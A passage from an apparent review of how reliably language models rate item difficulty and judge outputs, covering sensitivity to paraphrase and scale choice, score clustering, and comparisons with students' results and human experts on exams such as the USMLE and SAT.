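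Comparing the two kinds of judgement properly would require testing both with checked paraphrases, using the same models at the same temperature, and reporting the same statistics for each.

### Ratings that should move and don't

A model whose ratings depended little on the words it was given could get a near-perfect score on all of these tests. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) looked for this fault in moral judgements in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They edited 30 short descriptions of behaviour so that the text of each hardly changed but the meaning did, in one case by replacing a single letter. Each of 374 Americans rated how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to +4, in either the original or the edited versions, and four language models rated both.

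| Original and edited behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On average, the edits moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between ratings of the original and edited versions was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the edits changed the acts being rated, the 0.99 correlation means that the model gave almost the same ratings to different acts. It would have been an excellent result if the edits had only paraphrased the originals.

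The fault varied between models. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of that model that other researchers had trained on results from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, and a current frontier model would probably distinguish shaving someone from shaming him. The experiment also didn't test difficulty ratings directly.

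*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* provides some evidence on difficulty ratings. In a separate test, it added "students in" and a country's name to the prompt, and had four models rate all 1,031 questions for seven countries, including Brazil, Finland and the Dominican Republic. The ratings should change if students in those countries would find the questions harder or easier. The average ratings differed between countries by only about 0.35 points out of 10, and for three of the four models, the differences had no significant relation to the countries' ranking in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds.

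Finnish students don't take ENEM, so nobody knows how large the differences should have been. But for the same four models, switching templates typically changed a question's rating by more than a point, even though the exam and its students stayed the same.

A consistency test is more informative if it includes at least one change that should alter the estimates. Anthropic could add a prompt variant in which the worker lacks the background information that its prompt assumes and must find it first. If the estimates stayed the same, an r_log of 0.9 between the other wordings would be much less reassuring.

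## How much do ratings change when the scale changes?

A paraphrase can change the question by accident. That is less likely when only the range of numbers changes, so a change of scale is a cleaner test of consistency. If a model had one internal estimate for each item and merely expressed it in different units, its scores on any two scales would coincide after a linear mapping onto the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the estimate for an item lies 68% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top:

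| Scale | Exact score | Nearest whole number | Whole number mapped back to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 10 | 6.8 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 100 | 68 | 68 | 0.68 |
| −3 to 3 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.67 |

The exact scores all map back to 0.68. Rounding to whole numbers moves a mapped score by at most half a step, which is 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 5 and 0.005 on the scale from 0 to 100. If scores differ by more than rounding and ordinary variation between runs can explain, the scale has affected the judgement.

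Almost all studies of how ratings change with the scale ask models to rate something other than difficulty, such as the quality of an answer or the toxicity of a sentence.

### Rounding and favourite numbers

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) takes the view that a model encodes a continuous judgement and outputs a rounded version of it. Rounding loses information, as *TrustJudge* (2025) explains. Suppose a model rating items from 1 to 5 has a 95% chance of giving one item a 3 and a 5% chance of giving it a 4, while for another item the chances are 55% and 45%. The average ratings would be 3.05 and 3.45, but if the software always picks the most likely score, both items get a 3.

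A finer scale helps because it has more values to round to, but it helps much less than you would expect from the number of values. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models scored the quality of 15,406 chatbot responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values. Multiples of five made up 75% of one model's scores, 96% of another's and 99.6% of the third's. The third model, from DeepSeek, gave 70% of the responses one of four scores: 45, 65, 75 or 85.

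Gondara and colleagues measure a scale's effective number of levels by dividing 1 by the chance that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. If four scores were equally common, that chance would be 1 in 4, giving 4 effective levels. The scale from 0 to 100 had 7 to 10 effective levels, and a scale from 1 to 5 had 3.3 to 4.2. If difficulty ratings clustered in the same way, with about 8 effective levels, an average item in a benchmark of 1,000 would share its rating with about 125 others. A developer who wanted the hardest 50 might have to pick at random among tied items.

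The finer scale still ordered the responses a little better. For the DeepSeek model, the rank correlation with GPT-4's reference scores was 0.72 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.69 on the 1-to-5 scale. The other two models also did better on the finer scale.

Clustering can be far more extreme. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale that allowed half points. The 15 scores that the study examined closely were all either 3.5 or 7.5, even though the model's written justifications were coherent legal analyses.

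Difficulty ratings may not cluster at multiples of five. Of the 40 lowest and highest ratings that La Hadi and colleagues list for the fraction items, 9 are multiples of five, about what chance would produce. However, the rating 18 appears eight times.

Converting scores linearly from one scale to another works poorly when the numbers a model often gives fall at different points on the two scales. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on many scales while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model gave the maximum score to 79% of the answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which is 80% of the way up the scale. When scores on this second scale were converted to a scale from 0 to 100, an average of 82% of them across six benchmarks differed by more than 10 points from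 the scores the model gave directly on the 0 to 100 scale. An equally odd range, from 1.3 to 2.04, caused few problems because the model often answered 2.0, which is close to the top.

Nobody needs to use a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but the same mechanism can affect ratings on ordinary scales. If a model usually rates hard tasks 4 on a scale out of 5 but 85 on a scale out of 100, the mapped ratings are 0.80 and 0.85, and the difference has nothing to do with the task.

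Kim and colleagues found smaller changes with ordinary scales. Moving from a scale of 0 to 5 to one of 0 to 100 changed GPT-5-mini's average score on each benchmark by at most about 4 points out of 100. Individual scores moved by more than 10 points for 5% of solutions to maths problems and 24% of answers in a test of following detailed instructions. Some of these scores would probably have changed even if the same scale had been used twice.

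The effect also depends heavily on the model. When Kim and colleagues compared the scale from 0 to 5 with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 5% of scores from Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, as did 13% from GPT-5.4 and 99% from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

### Labels on the end points

A scale usually includes a few words about what its numbers mean, and if those words change along with the numbers, the ratings should change too. In the study by Gondara and colleagues, the top of the 1-to-5 scale was labeled "excellent" and the top of the 0-to-100 scale was labeled "flawless". An excellent response with one small flaw deserves 5 out of 5 on the first scale and perhaps 95 out of 100 on the second. Part of the difference between ratings on the two scales may therefore come from models following the instructions correctly.

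Difficulty prompts can easily have the same problem, because a bare difficulty score has no natural maximum. An expected percentage of correct answers has fixed end points, which is one reason to expect it to be more consistent across scales, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Kim and colleagues tested whether labelling the top of the scale would make scores on the awkward ranges more consistent, by telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. Without the label, 65% of maths solutions had scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from their scores on the 0-to-5 scale. With the label, only 3% did. For open-ended chat responses, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. Whether a chat response is excellent is more open to argument than whether a maths solution is correct.

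### Three scales and six benchmarks

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran the test on a larger range of judgements. Six models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Because the models could give fractional scores, rounding should not matter much. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC between a model's ratings on the three scales, for three of the models:

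| Benchmark | What the model rates | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | ethics of a decision | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ToxiGen | toxicity of a text | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TruthfulQA | truth of an answer | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| SummEval | quality of a summary | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| MT-Bench | quality of a chatbot's answer | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

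The models came close to passing on ethics, toxicity and similarity, but some failed badly on the quality of summaries and chatbot answers. The average ICC across all six models was 0.96 on MoralChoice, which covers ethics, and 0.74 on MT-Bench, which covers chatbot answers.

Some of the disagreement has causes other than the scale. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some ratings would have changed even if the scale had stayed the same. Chatbot answers that are mostly decent also vary less than sentences that range from friendly to hateful, which lowers the ICC for the chatbot answers.

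The second half of the study compared the models with people. Twelve graduate students rated 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales, with a week or more between sessions. Li, Zhao and colleagues then calculated the ICC between the students' average rating and the models' average rating:

| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
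| MoralChoice | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| ToxiGen | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SummEval | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MT-Bench | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| All 150 items | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Over all the items, the scale from 0 to 5 agreed best with people and the scale from 0 to 10 agreed worst. The paper's title announces this result, but it is a weak basis for choosing a scale. The average gap between the models and the students was 11.1% of the range on the scale from 0 to 5 and 12.2% on the scale from 0 to 10, a difference of about one point in a hundred. MT-Bench reverses the order. With only 25 items per benchmark, an ICC of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.15 to 0.75. (Every scale had the same items, so comparisons between scales are more precise than that, but not precise enough to settle gaps of a few hundredths.)

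The low figure for the 0 to 10 scale may also come as much from the students as from the models. Agreement among the six men was 0.90 on the 0 to 5 scale but 0.84 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The models' agreement with the men fell from 0.84 to 0.75, and their agreement with the women only from 0.83 to 0.81. The models agreed with one another slightly better on the 0 to 10 scale than on either other scale. A few noisy raters in one set of sessions could produce most of this pattern.

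### Four scales and ten models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten much newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. Each model used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompts, which ranged from a bare instruction to a long one that described each level and gave many examples. Each task therefore had 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt. Ten people rated each sentence in the sentiment set and 15 people rated each one in the toxicity set, always from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the models' ratings to that scale.

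The average rating from a combination of model, prompt and scale was typically within 0.11 points of the human average. But changing the scale while keeping the same model and prompt could shift the average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range.

Most of that comes from the scale from −3 to 3, where −3 means "not at all toxic". On average, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on this scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's explanation is that zero suggests "neutral". A model may give a harmless sentence about the weather a 0 to mean that nothing is wrong with it, but the conversion turns this into a 4 out of 7, or moderately toxic. Each such mistake adds three points, so giving about one sentence in ten a 0 instead of a −3 would be enough to produce the whole bias.

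The sentiment ratings support this explanation. Sentiment has a real neutral midpoint, and for sentiment the scale from −3 to 3 was no more biased than the scale from 1 to 7 (0.08 points for each). Longer prompts that spelled out the levels also reduced the problem for toxicity. If the scale from −3 to 3 is excluded, the average effect of changing the scale on toxicity ratings drops from 0.19 points to 0.07, and the largest effect drops from 0.93 to 0.29.

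Where zero belongs on a difficulty scale depends on how difficulty is defined. If difficulty is the share of students who fail, zero belongs at the bottom. On a Rasch model's scale, zero is usually an average item or an average student, and negative difficulties are common. A researcher who asks for ratings from −3 to 3 to match fitted difficulties should say what zero means, since a model might otherwise use it for "no difficulty at all".

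Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the largest source of variation. That needs some qualification for the rating tasks:

| Average shift from changing only this | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On toxicity, the scale mattered more than the model until the researchers removed one troublesome scale. The model had more effect on the direction of the errors. Switching models turned overrating into underrating, or the reverse, in 83% of comparisons, while switching scales did so in 40% to 53%. The model was also the main source of variation in a separate task, where the models marked answers as correct or incorrect.

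The choice of scale could also change which model looked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of the ten models for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. A team that picks the best of several models using one scale might have picked a different model using another.

### Why the two studies favour different scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly better results with scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than with seven-point scales, while an earlier study by Li, Zhao and colleagues got its best results with a scale of 0 to 5. These findings conflict only slightly, because 0 to 100 is the only scale both studies tested, and it came a close second in the earlier study.

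Li, Zhao and colleagues varied only the range, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff also varied the number of steps. Their prompts implied whole numbers on the seven-point scales and two decimal places on the scales from 0 to 1, which gives about 100 steps instead of seven. On a seven-point scale, a model that can only answer 3 or 4 can't match a human average of 3.4.

Rounding may explain nearly all of the difference in error between the two scales. On the scale from 0 to 100, the average error on a single sentence was 0.33 points for sentiment. If those errors follow a bell curve and rounding to a whole number adds an independent error anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the expected error rises to 0.40, close to the 0.41 observed on the scale from 1 to 7. For toxicity, the same calculation raises 0.54 to 0.59, and the observed figure was 0.61. So the finer scale probably let the models report their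 judgments more precisely without improving the judgments themselves.

The two studies also differ in their human ratings. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' study, students used all three scales, so a scale could do badly because people used it inconsistently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every scale with the same human ratings from 1 to 7, so only the models' ratings could change between scales.

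Neither study shows that one range is best in general. For a developer who rates difficulty, the more useful lesson is to use a scale with enough steps and keep it throughout a project.

### Effort and ability in numbers and in words

None of the studies reviewed here changed the numerical scale for rating difficulty while keeping the question the same. Those that collected difficulty ratings used different scales (1 to 10, 1 to 100, percentages or hours), but they also used different items and prompts, so comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of the scale.

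The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests whether models' ratings of their own effort and ability predict failure. Models attempted a task, then rated from 1 to 10 how much effort they had spent and how well they were able to solve it. To check consistency, the researchers had four models repeat this with ten phrases instead of numbers, from "not at all" through "to a moderate extent" to "completely / to the fullest extent". They then converted the phrases back to numbers from 1 to 10 and calculated the ICC.

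In a separate check, the models kept the numbers but rated each quality on its own instead of together with six others. This gives a rough idea of how much the ratings change when the scale stays the same:

| Model | Effort, numbers against words | Effort, same scale | Ability, numbers against words | Ability, same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
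| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Switching to words made almost no difference to ability ratings, except for Llama's. It lowered agreement on effort ratings for all four models, especially GPT-5.2 mini and Llama. Each ICC is an average over a handful of tasks, such as unscrambling words or finding checkmate in one move. The ICCs are still high, given that items within one task probably vary less in difficulty than a mixed set would.

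The different end labels may explain part of the drop for effort. On the numerical scale, 1 meant "little effort", while the lowest phrase on the verbal scale was "not at all". A model that had spent a little effort could correctly answer 1 on the numerical scale and choose the second or third phrase on the verbal one, which the absolute-agreement ICC would count as a disagreement.

Effort spent also differs from task difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models how much effort they had put in, rather than how much the task required, because they wanted the models to judge their own performance. The models had also just attempted each task, whereas most difficulty ratings come from a model that has only read it. An attempt gives a model more information, so its ratings may well be steadier than ratings from reading alone.

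## Do the ratings match how hard people find the tasks?

Experienced teachers and exam writers don't predict people's results perfectly, so it would be unfair to expect a model's ratings to.

### How well human experts predict difficulty

For decades, exam boards have asked experts to estimate difficulty, with very mixed results. Kolesnikova and colleagues review this work and report correlations of about 0 to 0.9 between experts' estimates and test-takers' results. In one study they cover, individual judges' estimates of the percentage passing had correlations of 0.40 to 0.85 with the true percentages. Averages over several judges did better, at 0.80 to 0.87, because the judges' individual mistakes partly cancelled out. But in another study from the review, groups of judges stayed below 0.50 despite extensive training.

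Even people who know the students can misjudge how hard a test will be for them. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to predict how their own sixth-grade students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The predictions were not very accurate, and they were less accurate for borderline students than for the whole group. In earlier studies, experts rated items one at a time, and Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, describe the results as mostly disappointing.

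A very small amount of real data can beat an expert. According to *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* (2020), results from fewer than ten test-takers can match the full population's results better than expert judgement does. A short calculation shows why. If n randomly chosen students try every question, the correlation between their results and the whole population's is about

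r = √(V / (V + E/n))

V is the variance between questions in the share of correct answers, and E is the average variance of a single student's answer, scored 0 or 1. Suppose students get 65% right on average, and the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across questions. Then V is 0.0225, E is 0.205, and ten students give a correlation of 0.72. Under these assumptions, a rating with a correlation of 0.45 is about as informative as the answers of two or three students, and a panel of experts with a correlation of 0.80 is about as informative as the answers of 16.

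Few studies compare models and experts on the same questions. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) did so with university exams on neural networks and machine learning. According to a summary by Kolesnikova and colleagues, the models' direct ratings had rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.35 with the students' results, and the professors did worse.

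### Twenty-one models on four exams

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison of models with students, covering 21 models and about 4,200 questions. The questions come from the USMLE (the US medical licensing exam), Cambridge English reading tests, and both halves of the SAT, a US college admission test. More than 300 medical students had answered each USMLE question. The SAT questions are labeled only as easy, medium or hard. The models rated the questions' difficulty as observers, with the correct answer in the prompt.

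The table gives rank correlations between the ratings and the students' difficulty for some of the models:

| Model | USMLE | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
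| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The overall average of 0.28 understates what a good model can do, because it includes several small, old models whose ratings had almost no relation to the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, which is within the range for individual human experts but far below the better panels. The best results on the Brazilian exam in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* were similar.

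GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model than GPT-4.1, but its average correlation was only 0.34. It had the highest correlation of any model on the medical questions, but did worse than GPT-3.5 on SAT maths. Part of the reason is probably that the advanced models' ratings cluster towards the easy end of the scale, while the students' results are widely spread. Clustering alone wouldn't lower a rank correlation, but with only three labels, a model that rates most SAT questions as easy must give them all the same label, which hides the differences between them. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.1 on the Cambridge questions, where the scale ran to 100.

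Medical questions were the hardest to rate. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, suggest that this is because writers of these exams follow guidelines that forbid padding, trick information and needlessly complicated wording, so the text contains few outward signs of difficulty. In a 2024 competition on the same USMLE questions, 17 teams submitted 43 sets of predictions, and the winner's rank correlation was 0.25.

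Newer models do better on this material. When Xiong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 for direct ratings, the rank correlation was 0.44 on 201 of the USMLE questions and 0.49 on 158 questions from the PANCE, a certification exam for physician assistants. With so few questions, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1. The PANCE difficulty values are not public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Some of the improvement over GPT-5's 0.36 may come from the prompt, which was clearer than most. It specified who the examinees were and asked for a percentile among the exam's own questions.

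### Nearly the right order, but the wrong level

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, looked more closely at reading and writing questions labeled easy, medium or hard. Their study is not an independent confirmation, because it shares authors with Li and colleagues' study and seems to use the same SAT questions (both sets have 1,338 questions without figures).

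Its main measure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes calling an easy question hard four times as much as calling it medium. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the prompted models, with a kappa of 0.578 at a temperature of zero, and labelled 62% of the questions correctly. That kappa is somewhat inflated because it is the best of more than 20 combinations of model, prompt and settings, tested on only 217 questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.447 at a temperature of 1, and 0.339 with a different prompt on all 1,338 questions. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, scored 0.625.

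The newer models did far worse, with a kappa of 0.198 for GPT-5 and 0.197 for GPT-5.4. The study gives percentages, which convert to the following numbers of questions:

| Label from student data | GPT-4.1 (easy / medium / hard) | GPT-5 (easy / medium / hard) | GPT-5.4 (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (77 questions) | 42 / 34 / 1 | 77 / 0 / 0 | 74 / 3 / 0 |
| Medium (75) | 5 / 64 / 6 | 67 / 8 / 0 | 69 / 4 / 2 |
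| Hard (65) | 3 / 34 / 28 | 37 / 28 / 0 | 37 / 25 / 3 |

GPT-5 never used the label "hard", but 28 of the 36 questions it called medium were hard for students, and none were easy. GPT-4.1 called 35 questions hard, and 28 of them were hard for students. A teacher looking for hard questions would therefore do about equally well with the questions GPT-5 called medium or those GPT-4.1 called hard. GPT-5 was much worse at separating easy questions from medium ones, so its overall ranking was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1. The two models still differ much less in rank correlation than in kappa.

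The prompt didn't define the difficulty labels, so GPT-5 could have been correctly rating how hard the questions are for an educated adult, who may well find most of them easy. If that were the only problem, a few labelled examples should have fixed it, but three examples only raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.198 to between 0.22 and 0.25. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student helped much more, raising its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433 on the larger set.

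### When the models take the exams

Another way to get difficulty from models is to count their mistakes. Li and colleagues had the 21 models answer the questions, then fitted a Rasch model to the answers as if the models were a class of students. The rank correlation between the resulting difficulties and the students' was 0.13 on the USMLE, 0.31 on the Cambridge tests, and 0.30 and 0.39 on the two halves of the SAT. Li and colleagues' conclusion that models' mistakes are a worse guide to human difficulty than their stated ratings is true for GPT-4.1's ratings, but the average model's ratings did only about as well as the mistakes (0.13, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41).

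The models made too few mistakes for their results to be a useful measure of difficulty. On 76% of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models were correct. The same was true of 70% of the questions in the third that students found hardest. When almost all the models solve two questions, the results can't show which is harder.

Asking a strong model to act like a weak student doesn't solve this. In the same study, role-play usually changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o answered 95.2% of the medical questions correctly without a role and 96.0% as a weak student.

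When the role-playing models rated difficulty instead, a single role sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Averaging four ratings, one given with no role and one each as a weak, an average and a strong student, worked better. This raised the overall average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging cancelling noise. On the SAT, averaging probably also helps by breaking many of the ties, since an average of four labels can take nine values instead of three.

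Role-play worked much better in *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used 631 maths questions from a national assessment of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Each model played a class of 300 students at four levels of skill, and the prompt described what students at each level can do. The correlation between the simulated and real shares of correct answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and the grade. Averaging three top-performing models gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.82, though the researchers picked those three using the same questions.

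The best simulations came from Google's Gemma models, which solve roughly three-quarters of these questions when not given a role, rather than from the models that solve more than 90%. This may explain why the two studies disagree. A weaker model makes mistakes of its own, and some of them are on questions that students also get wrong.

Simulated students often make different mistakes from real ones. The most popular wrong answer in the simulated class matched the real students' in 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. On a question with four options, picking one of the three wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time, which is higher than the 20% to 25% that Acquaye and colleagues use as the chance level.

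Li and colleagues also tested whether the models gave higher ratings to the questions they got wrong themselves. They measured the chance that a model rated a question it had failed higher than one it had solved, where 0.5 is chance level. The average was 0.56, and GPT-5's was the highest at 0.67. They call this "metacognitive blindness", which is too strong a conclusion from this test. They asked the models how difficult each question was, not whether they would fail it. A model that perfectly predicted how hard students find the questions would still get about 0.5 if its own mistakes were unrelated to theirs. GPT-5 answered 98% of the SAT reading and writing questions correctly, so its figure for those questions is based on about 30 mistakes.

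### One hundred divided by a half

In the arithmetic study by La Hadi and colleagues, the four AI systems gave 100 ÷ ½ an average difficulty rating of 12.3 out of 100, but only 34.2% of the undergraduates answered it correctly. The question had four options, so if every student who couldn't solve it guessed at random, only about 12% knew that the answer is 200.

The students' errors followed a pattern, though. Their most common wrong answers were 50 and 100. Someone who halves 100 gets 50, which looks right to anyone who believes division always makes a number smaller. Other fraction items lead to similar mistakes. For 2/3 − 3/5, a common wrong answer was 1/2, which comes from subtracting the numerators and the denominators separately.

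Over all 32 items, the ratings matched difficulty much better than this example suggests. Their rank correlations with the share of students who answered wrongly ranged from 0.60 for Copilot to 0.78 for Claude, which compares well with individual human experts. Most items without fractions followed the general trend, and the items whose difficulty the models consistently underestimated were among the 11 with fractions.

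La Hadi and colleagues suggest that the models rate an item by how early schools teach it. This explanation fits the pattern, but they inferred it from the errors and did not test it. The models might also have given 100 ÷ ½ a low rating because it takes one step and uses small numbers, or because they solve it easily.

### Does the curriculum explain the errors?

People make a similar mistake, and the link to textbooks is clearer in their case. In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked maths teachers and education researchers to order problems by how hard students would find them. The predictions closely matched a view of learning implicit in textbooks but differed systematically from students' results. The teachers tended to expect equations to be easier than problems in words. In results Koedinger later presented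 in a talk, algebra students solved 70% of story problems, 61% of word problems and only 42% of equations. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by and for teachers, so their ratings could easily reflect the same view.

A stricter test compares questions for a single school year. If models considered only when a topic is taught, their ratings should barely predict which of those questions are harder. This happened in one experiment, where Acquaye and colleagues asked models directly what percentage of students in a grade would answer each question correctly. The correlations with the real percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14, and GPT-4o did about as badly.

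The primary-school mathematics experiment by Kolesnikova and colleagues points the other way. It also used one grade for each topic, yet the models ordered the questions fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.72 for addition and 0.77 for subtraction. When every question is an addition problem for the same grade, the model has to use something other than the date of the lesson. (The test isn't watertight, since schools teach small sums before large ones.)

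A likely explanation is that the models rate difficulty by the amount of work visible in the question. Adding two long numbers with several carries looks harder than adding 3 and 4, and it is. But little about 100 ÷ ½ looks hard, because the difficulty comes from a student's false belief. This would explain the good results on simple arithmetic and the bad ones on fractions. GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.55 on SAT maths, however, and this doesn't explain why it did so badly on the American questions.

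Expertise may also affect how well people judge difficulty. *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (2000), also by Nathan and Koedinger, surveyed 105 teachers and found that high school teachers predicted students' performance worse than elementary and middle school teachers did. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, trainee teachers with more advanced maths education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. In people, the effect of knowing more maths is hard to separate from the effect of spending more time with textbooks.

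Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with four levels of reasoning effort on the reading and writing questions. Its kappa was 0.410 with minimal reasoning, 0.294 with low, 0.198 with medium and 0.217 with high. With more reasoning it labelled almost none of the hard questions correctly. The curriculum can't explain the drop, because changing the reasoning effort doesn't change what the model has learned. A better guess is that when the model works through a question and solves it easily, it rates the question as easy for everyone. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from one model and 217 questions.

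A direct test would be to tell the model which misconceptions are common and see whether its ratings of the fraction items rise. La Hadi and colleagues suggested this test but did not run it. Teachers can learn to anticipate wrong answers. Loughborough University describes sessions in which teachers predicted how many students would choose each wrong option, and their accuracy improved most over the first three sessions.

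### What agreement among models shows

In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, especially among the advanced models. This agreement shows that the models are responding to something in the questions, and a user who switches to another good model will probably get a similar order. But if the models share a mistake, their agreement makes the mistaken ratings look correct.

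The amount of shared error can be estimated from what happens when ratings are averaged. If each of k raters has a correlation of r with the truth, and any two of them have a correlation of c with each other, the correlation between their average and the truth is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If the raters' errors are independent, c equals r². On SAT maths, the 14 best models had an average r of 0.485, so with independent errors their average rating would have had a correlation of about 0.90. Li and colleagues got 0.66 from averaging 14 models, after which adding weaker models made the result worse. Working backwards, this implies that c was about 0.5, roughly twice what independent errors would produce. Even an unlimited number of models like these would only reach about 0.68. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.)

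Some of this shared error would affect any rater, because students' results depend on how their teachers taught the topic and whether they had practised it, which the text of a question doesn't show. Human experts also share mistakes, as the algebra teachers did, although the best panels have reached correlations above 0.8.

A model's agreement with itself is no better evidence that its ratings are right. Xiong and colleagues asked models which of two PANCE questions was harder, then asked again with the order swapped. Gemma 3 27B chose the same question both times for 82% of the pairs, but those consistent choices were right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its successor, Gemma 4 31B, was consistent on only slightly more pairs (86%), but it was right on 67% of those.

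Four systems from different companies rated the difficulty of 100 ÷ ½ a total of 20 times, and every rating was between 6 and 18 out of 100. A fifth system would probably have given a low rating too. If ten of the undergraduates had tried the question, there is a 91% chance that at least half would have got it wrong.

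## Do estimated completion times match the time people take?

Completion times are measured in hours, which mean the same thing to everyone and have a true zero, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task. Scores out of 10 lack both properties, so an item rated 4 isn't twice as hard as one rated 2. Researchers can also use hours to put almost any kind of work on the same scale, such as a bug fix and a legal memo, and can check the estimates against a clock.

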